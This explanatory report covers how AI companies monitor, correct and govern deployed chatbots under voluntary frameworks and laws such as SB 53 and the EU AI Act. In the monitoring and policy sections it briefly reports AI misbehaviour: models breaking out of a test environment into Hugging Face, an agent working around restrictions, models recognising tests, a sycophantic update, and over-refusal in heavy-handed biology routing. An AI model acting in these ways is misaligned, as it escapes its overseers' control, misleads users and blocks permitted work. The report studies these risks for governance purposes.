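# Self-Regulation of AI Systems by the Companies That Run Them: Design, Evidence and Conflicts of Interest

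## What self-regulation of AI systems means

Self-regulation of AI systems means that the company running an AI system also writes its rules, monitors its behavior, decides what counts as a problem and fixes it. The company's rules, monitoring, decision procedures and disclosures together form its self-regulatory framework. Some of this work happens before release, in training and testing, but much of it can only happen afterwards, because people use chatbots in ways that testers did not anticipate. Measuring a system's behavior after release is called post-deployment monitoring.

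Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regulated their own chatbots before any law on advanced AI existed. Since 2024 several legislatures have passed such laws, and most of these laws build on the companies' own policies.

### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

Regulatory arrangements differ in who writes the rules, who monitors compliance, who judges whether a breach has occurred and who can punish it. In pure self-regulation, the company does all four. For example, a company might write a rule that its chatbot must not give instructions for making explosives. Its staff and software sample conversations, and its safety team decides whether a given reply broke the rule. The company also chooses the consequence, which may be to retrain the model, close a user's account or do nothing. Customers can leave, employees can quit and newspapers can embarrass the firm, which gives them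 some leverage, but nobody outside the company has a duty to monitor it or the power to compel a change.

Under state regulation, a legislature writes the rule, a public agency monitors compliance, and the agency or a court judges and punishes violations. The clearest case in AI is the list of bans in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page names nine, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ban on social scoring applies whether or not a company thinks the practice does harm. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed in December 2026.

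Some mixed forms fall between the two: the law requires a company to write a policy and follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the model for most of them. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company still writes the policy and does most of the monitoring, but the state's Attorney General can sue it for breaking that policy.

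*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes quickly, so legislating early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Companies also have much of the relevant expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check.

Punishing a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to write a policy that is hard to violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies of twelve AI companies and finds that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development. It adds that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a company's own framework under SB 53. The companies wrote those policies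 before SB 53 took effect, so its fines are unlikely to explain the wording, but the wording does limit what the state can now fine them for.

Purely voluntary rules also have defenders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, grant that such rules let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk, and follow one standard across countries with different legal systems. But a company can decline to join, keep only some of its promises, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Even a well-meaning company may struggle with measures that work only if its competitors and suppliers also adopt them.

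### What a deployed system consists of

The thing that a company regulates after release is more than a model. A deployed system is an AI model in use together with what surrounds it: instructions, filters, routing between models, tools and the app. The layers are easiest to see by following one message through them. (Companies arrange the layers differently, and not every product has all of them.)

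Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has lost her job and cannot see the point of going on. Her message first reaches the app, which includes the screen, her account, any age check or usage limits, stored notes from earlier conversations and a button for reporting bad replies. The app sends the message to a router, software that picks which of several models will answer. A company might send everyday questions to a small, cheap model and sensitive ones to a slower, more capable one.

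The system places instructions ahead of the user's message before passing both to the chosen model. In these instructions, which users normally can't see, the company sets the tone, rules out certain topics and explains what to do when somebody mentions suicide. The model then produces a reply. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted and which determine how an input becomes an output. It may use tools while producing the reply, such as a web search to find a local crisis line. Filters, usually smaller models that score text for one particular danger, check the user's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. Above a certain score, they block the reply or display a helpline number.

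Training a new model from scratch takes months and generally ends in an announcement. The other layers are much quicker to change. An engineer can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. Lowering a filter's cut-off from 0.9 to 0.7 is even quicker, and the filter will then catch more people in real trouble but also interrupt more people who are quoting a song. The company can also train a model further without changing its name. In each case the user sees the same app and product name but gets different behaviour. A change is a silent update if the company gives no public notice tied to a version and a date.

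A test result therefore applies to one configuration at one time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that misuse is hard to anticipate because a system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, tool integrations and interactions with other software. A researcher who sends questions straight to a model through the programming interface may be testing something quite different from what the woman in the example is using.

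The law only partly covers changes that companies make to a model after release. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any further training, and the definition does not mention instructions, filters or routing. The developer must also explain in its own framework how it determines when a modification is large enough to require disclosure, so the company largely decides which changes after release the public hears about.

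### Four levels of effect

If the company behind this chatbot promises that it will handle distress well, four separate things determine whether the promise does any good.

The first is the commitment, meaning what the company has said in public. Here it might be a page stating that the chatbot recognises signs of suicidal thinking and directs people to help. Anyone can check whether the page exists and how precise it is.

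Practice is what people at the company then do. They might hire clinicians, write several hundred test conversations, build a filter for signs of crisis and schedule staff to review the conversations it flags. Outsiders can't see most of this unless the company discloses it, an employee reveals it or an auditor is given access.

System behaviour is what the chatbot does in real conversations, including those in Portuguese and those that run to two hundred messages. Outside testers can measure part of this behaviour, but the company can measure more because it holds the records of actual use.

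The measure of harm is whether fewer users hurt themselves than otherwise would have. This is the hardest of the four to establish, because the company sees the conversation but rarely what the person did next, and because people who confide in a chatbot late at night were often already at risk.

Evidence at one level does not show that the next has been met. A company can publish the page and hire nobody. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give an illusion of action in this way while the company changes nothing. A company can also hire excellent clinicians and still run a chatbot that loses track in long conversations. The chatbot may produce the helpline number every time without reducing harm, if users learn to ignore the number or stop mentioning how they feel.

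A lack of published proof is also weak evidence that a company is not keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may keep a commitment without publishing proof, for example because details of its security would help an attacker.

### From voluntary promises to law

The first major commitments that AI companies made to a government came in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a set of eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. As Wang and colleagues describe them, the eight covered:

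- testing by internal and external attackers ("red-teaming")
- sharing information about risks
- securing model weights
- rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated content
- public reporting
- research on risks to society
- work on society's greatest challenges

The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. They also had little to do with systems already in use, because the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. None of the eight was a commitment to monitor released systems, though rewarding vulnerability reports and sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards come close.

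In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It sets capability thresholds, such as being able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for a model that reaches them. In May 2024, at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve such frameworks by 2025.

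Legislators then adopted the form that the industry had invented. In the opening findings of SB 53, the California legislature notes that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. New York's legislature used nearly the same words in the amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

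The European Union adopted the same device through legislation. Its AI Act puts binding duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, and signatories must supply the EU's AI Office with a framework that meets set criteria.

Not all of this law is in force yet.

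| Law | Role of the company's own framework | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Signatories of the Code of Practice submit one to the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Company duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Company must write, publish and follow one | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
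| New York, RAISE Act | Same duty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same duty, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

California's starting date comes from Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and New York's comes from the State Senate's page on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates and confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit.

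The fines in California and the EU differ more than the duties do. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The European maximum reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) is at least fifteen times that share. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the European Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and have a model withdrawn.

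Powers of this kind still depend on someone noticing a problem, usually the company. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the New York and Illinois laws will allow 72 hours. In all three states, the period begins when the developer discovers the incident or has reason to believe that it happened.

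The American laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. No federal statute has preempted it, and the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

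All three state laws are narrow. They define a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that answers suicidal users badly does not meet this definition, even if it does so in a thousand conversations with different people. The EU's rules are broader, since providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). But under the three state laws, a company that breaks its promise about distress has not broken its frontier framework, so any penalty would have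 to come from another law.

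## How companies monitor and correct systems in use

The three state laws don't cover how a chatbot responds to users in distress, so the company that made the promise has to check for itself whether the chatbot behaves as promised. Suppose the company rewrites the chatbot's instructions to make replies shorter. The replies get shorter, but once a conversation passes a hundred messages, the chatbot now often fails to suggest a crisis line to users who mention suicide.

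Correcting a fault in a chatbot takes seven steps. Software or a user signals that something is wrong. Safety staff decide whether the problem is real and how serious it is (triage). Engineers look for the cause (diagnosis), change the system (correction) and test it again (retest). Managers approve the new version for users (release), and the company decides what to tell the public (disclosure). If any of the first six steps fails, the fault remains in the version people use. If only disclosure fails, users get a repaired chatbot, but the people affected by the fault may never learn of it.

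### Noticing the problem

Companies get their fastest signals from filters that work in real time. Anthropic runs several at once on conversations with its chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), each is a Claude model adapted to detect one kind of violation. When a filter flags a possible violation, software can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes similar filters that check both requests for pictures and the finished pictures.

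Running a second model on every message is expensive. Anthropic's first filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cheaper two-stage design. A simple detector screens all traffic using numbers the model already computes as it writes. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter, which checks the user's message and the reply together. This design cut the extra computing cost to about 1%, and in a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

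A filter detects only what it was built to detect. For example, a filter for dangerous text will let through a reply that leaves out a needed crisis line, because the reply contains no dangerous text.

Slower review is more likely to catch omissions, because a stronger model can read the whole conversation after it has ended. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried this. Reasoning models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. They quote their evidence, score the severity from 0 to 7 and group similar cases. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and the resulting code deleted all of the user's data. The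 mistake was hard to spot until the user came back and complained.

This method depends on users reacting to bad answers. Someone who enjoys a harmful answer gives no sign of trouble, and a person in despair may not sound any worse when the system fails to give them a crisis line number.

Anthropic's Clio doesn't need a list of faults to begin with. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

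1. A model notes a few features of each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software turns the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and groups the nearest ones together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The groups go into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, from broad headings down to narrow ones.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it knew in advance. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company can afford to analyze conversations in large numbers.

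Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. It found a large group of accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for detecting a rare event, such as a single case of extreme misuse. In the crisis-line example, Clio would probably produce a group of conversations about suicidal feelings, but an analyst would still have to think of comparing the long ones with the short ones.

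User reports cost the least to collect of any signal, but they are also the most skewed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, for which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Google, consider complaints and serious incidents unlikely to be enough on their own for health uses, and call for continuous checks as well. Someone in a suicidal crisis is especially unlikely to report that the system failed to show a helpline.

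Companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic offers substantial rewards for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get past its safeguards on many questions. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks or stolen credentials. These outsiders may have skills and motives that the company's own testers lack, but they look for attacks, so these arrangements don't cover faults that harm ordinary users when no attacker is involved.

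The same is true of investigations into abusive accounts. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in activity and compares them with outside reports. It also has a model summarise each exchange and then judge the summaries together, which can expose an influence operation whose individual requests look harmless. Anthropic uses these summaries to direct human reviewers to the conversations that most need reading. OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out escalating penalties for businesses that build on its models. Repeated high-risk requests lead to an error and a warning email. If the requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

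Companies also monitor the AI agents that their own staff use, which can run programs and change files. Anthropic reports that this monitoring detected its Mythos 5.1 model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). That could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, and the figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

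### Sorting real problems from false alarms

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, with limited access to user information. How much these staff can do depends on what share of the flags are correct, and that share is surprisingly low for rare problems.

Take a million conversations, of which 0.15% show a serious problem. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (The numbers are invented, but a company would be pleased with a filter this good.)

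| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No serious problem | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are correct, or about 12%. The filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 666 times as many harmless conversations as serious ones.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, checking all the flags from a million conversations takes about 945 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work for one person. About 830 of those hours are spent on false alarms. A large chatbot handles far more than a million conversations. Reviewers who find nothing in seven flags out of eight may also start to skim. Banning accounts based on the flags alone would punish mostly innocent people, which is one reason Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's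 groups.

A stricter second check helps a lot. If it cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, the rate Anthropic reports for its two-stage filter, about 500 false flags would remain and nearly three in four flags would be correct. This optimistically assumes that the second check discards no real cases. Even this improvement becomes inadequate as the problem gets rarer. With one serious case in 100,000 conversations, the improved filter would produce 9 correct flags and about 500 false ones.

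The number of flags doesn't show how common the problem is either. Here the filter flags 1.13% of conversations, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. Changes in the number of flags can also be misleading. If serious cases doubled to 3,000, flags would rise by only 12%, because most flags are false alarms. If engineers instead halved the false-alarm rate, flags would fall by 44% with no change in the number of serious cases. A company that published the falling count would appear to have made its system safer when it had only improved its filter.

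There is a standard correction. If the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are known:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.15%, the correct figure. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If a company believes that rate is 1.1% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 0.04%, about a quarter of the correct figure.

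Having people read a random sample of all conversations, both flagged and unflagged, is safer. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain 15 serious cases on average, though the number could easily be 8 or 23 by chance. Finding the serious cases that the filter missed is even harder this way, because only about one in 6,600 unflagged conversations contains one.

Anthropic has used Clio to look for what its filters miss, with less effort. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the scores with the filters' flags for each group of conversations. The two agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the filters had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster can take. The filters had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted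 to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The weakness of this method is that the researchers treated the model's scores as correct, so it would not reveal errors that the model and the filters shared.

### Finding the cause and correcting it

Suppose reviewers have confirmed that a system no longer suggests a crisis line in long conversations. Engineers then have to work out which layer of the system is responsible. They can run the same conversations with the old instructions and the new, keeping everything else fixed. They need to repeat the test many times because a model can answer the same message differently on each run. If the suggestion comes back with the old instructions, the change in instructions caused the problem. The diagnosis is much harder if the company changed a filter and the routing in the same week, or kept no exact record of what was running when.

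Rollback, a return to the previous version, is usually the quickest correction. Here engineers could restore the old instructions within an hour, but the long replies would return. Rolling back a whole model has greater drawbacks, because every fault the newer model had fixed comes back. Rollback also works only if the company still controls the system. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, other people keep their copies whatever the company does next. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "impossible to retract".

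The company could instead write better instructions within hours, telling the chatbot to be brief except when a user may be in danger. Anthropic (2026), on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, keeps a 2024 plan that treats such changes as a fallback for when engineers can't immediately patch a newly discovered jailbreak. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own site, claude.ai, improved how its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests, compared with the same model reached through the programming interface without them. But a business that connects to the model directly and writes its own instructions doesn't get the fix. Instructions can also affect conversations they were never meant for, which is how the crisis line went missing.

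Changing a filter's cut-off is even quicker, but reducing missed cases this way increases false alarms, and vice versa. Retraining the filter can reduce both but takes longer. Rerouting certain conversations is quick once the router exists, though users who have done nothing wrong may get worse answers.

Anthropic combined filters and routing when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, so it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

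The repair took several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules for what the filter allows and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the filter and tested it again. In Anthropic's tests, the new version cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

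This is an unusually complete public account of a correction. Paying customers wanted this correction, and Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for the inconvenience it removed. On misuse, Anthropic says only that the retrained filter still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research.

Retraining the model is the deepest correction a company can make. Anthropic's safety staff can ask the training team to change the reward models, which score a model's replies during training and so determine what it learns. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic also works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, and passes what it learns from that work to the training team, partly so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to talk. Retraining affects everyone who uses the new model, including businesses that give it their own instructions. But it takes weeks or longer and can change behaviour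 unrelated to the fault, so the company has to repeat its other tests too.

### Testing and releasing the correction

Passing a retest on the conversations that exposed a fault proves little, since engineers may have tuned the correction to exactly those conversations. Another weakness of artificial tests is that models can often distinguish them from real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the company's method for testing a new model on real conversations. Software takes recent conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Graders then count how often the new replies go wrong. After release, the company makes the same count on live traffic to check how accurate its forecast was.

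OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations. It recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, but made its forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst were off by a factor of about ten. GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests 5.1% of the time and real ones 5.4% of the time, so it evidently couldn't tell them apart.

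The method would suit the crisis-line fault well, because real traffic includes conversations of more than a hundred messages, which few people would write by hand for a test. However, OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also covers only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and they may differ from those who opt out. The company is better placed than outsiders to run this kind of test. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of conversations, but the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data.

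Companies can release a new system in stages. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues list silent shadow trials, in which the system runs without its answers reaching anyone, followed by pilots and gradual rollouts. Many software companies also run live A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or new version and compare what happens. Unlike the other signals, these tests provide good evidence that the change caused a difference between large groups, because chance alone decides who gets which version.

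The result of a live comparison depends on what the company measures. If it measures thumbs-up ratings and return visits, a chatbot that flatters people may score higher. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was excessively flattering. Comparisons need very large groups to detect differences in rare harms. In the crisis-line case, a live comparison would also leave some users with a known fault, which is hard to justify when the company could repair it for everyone.

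The company then has to decide whether to tell anyone. The system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, contains a dated list of changes. An entry from June 11, 2026, two days after release, records that the safeguard on requests about developing frontier AI models was changed to send them to an Opus model. Outside testers can use such an entry to work out which version a result belongs to. A company that fixed the crisis-line fault by editing its instructions could easily publish nothing, which would make the fix a silent update like the original mistake.

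### Monitoring and privacy

Most of these methods require software or staff to read what people wrote, often about their health, their work or their families. Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of its notes on each conversation, and then out of the group summaries. Software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains something private. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues present this as evidence from testing, not as a mathematical guarantee. A later paper, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), examines how to extract private information from such summaries.

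Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy protections when it uses the system for safety monitoring rather than research on general usage. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see them. Anthropic needs to be able to identify accounts so that it can ban abusers.

Business customers have had more say. Many had arranged "zero data retention", under which Anthropic analysed their conversations and discarded them at once. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this makes serious misuse too hard to detect, because an attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic therefore kept the data for 30 days when organisations used Fable 5. After regulated industries objected, it announced a compromise in September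 that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

Under the new arrangement, flags can go straight to the customer without anyone at Anthropic reading them. The customer then has to find staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Unless customers report back on which flags were right, Anthropic can no longer use the reviews to improve the filter.

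Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, suggest that monitoring should burden consumers less than industry, because consumers' conversations are personal. They also warn that governments scanning people's chats would limit political freedom. Anthropic's retention rules instead weigh more heavily on consumers. The company already kept consumers' conversations, so the June change did not affect them, and the customer-held storage is for organisations. Banks and hospitals can negotiate their terms, while the woman who has lost her job can only accept hers or stop using the chatbot.

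### What companies monitor least

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, sorts monitoring into six categories. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers.

| Category | Question | A difficulty that the report records |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Detecting gradual decline |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
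| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Little knowledge of how use changes people's behaviour |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Models that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit |

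Most of the methods that Anthropic and OpenAI describe belong under security, because filters, bounties and account investigations are used mainly to find people misusing the system. OpenAI's replayed conversations and its review of users' moods deal largely with functionality, and any company selling a service has its own reasons to keep it running. The workshop participant's complaint about terms of service was about models that others adapt after release. It fits these two companies less well, since both ban accounts for breaking their rules.

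That leaves human factors and large-scale impacts as the least covered areas. Rao and colleagues think human factors may be underexplored, partly because the topic took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the published papers. This comparison measures what people said and wrote, not what companies do, but the companies' own documents suggest similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't observe the effects of a conversation in the world. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues hope monitoring will one day extend to patients' health, and name separately held data as an obstacle.

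## Company policies for deciding what to do about a risk

A company that finds a danger in its system has to decide how much of that danger to accept. For everyday faults, such as the missing crisis line, staff mostly decide case by case. For the most severe risks, the large developers have written down the decision rule in advance, in their frontier safety frameworks, so that they don't have to work out from scratch whether to hold a model back when it is finished and customers are waiting.

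### From threshold to decision

This kind of framework links a threshold, a safeguard, evidence that the safeguard works and a consequence if it doesn't. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

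The threshold concerns what a model could do, because waiting for an actual attack would be too late to prevent it, so staff test the model before release. No test can cover every possible attacker, so the decision depends largely on whether the company must show that a model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed list of tests and began to require a positive case that a model was well short of the threshold. It couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

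Those safeguards include filters (with exemptions for vetted users), bug bounties and security controls on the model's weights. The security controls matter because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters.

The company then needs evidence that the safeguards work, and one source is attack testing. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the system matched or beat the hundreds of bounty hunters. This is good evidence that Anthropic can find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that few remain.

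Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model if its safeguards were inadequate. It now says it expects to keep meeting the standard for safeguards but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The current policy doesn't automatically stop a release if the safeguards fall short.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) defined a series of increasing AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required protections. Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its protections could handle. After several revisions, that promise was still in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

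After the first year Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four lapses:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without first changing the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
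- In one subject, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. The third looks like the most serious, because a test that underestimates a model can fail to show that it has crossed a threshold. Anthropic responded to that breach by tracking such gaps, and to the other three by changing the policy. Version 2.0 doubled the testing interval to six months, clarified the ambiguous passage and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic lengthened the interval because it had found that the three-month deadline pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. Even so, the company itself decided how serious its breaches were and changed most of the rules it had broken.

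Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic dropped a promise to have the next safety level's tests ready by the time it built models at the current level. On May 14 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only those working for a state. It reasoned that weapons misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the filters than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but the change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had to protect to that standard.

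Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, dated February 2026. The new version separated the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It also dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on December 2, 2026, it listed version 3.4, in force since July 8, as current.

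### Reports, goals and promises about competitors

Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must describe its safeguards, estimate the risk that remains and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

The reports are long chains of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report rates undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". Four claims support this, and none puts the chance lower than "unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are partly independent. If models can recognise tests,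 for example, that could weaken several pieces of evidence at once.

Anthropic's own experts write the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve it and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other companies' risks. Outside reviewers must also comment on it in some circumstances.

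The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It set the automated jailbreak finder as one of these goals in February 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027 and "moderate confidence" of success, and declared it complete on October 6. A dated goal is easier to check than a promise to improve testing, but Anthropic also wrote the comparison used to judge whether it had succeeded.

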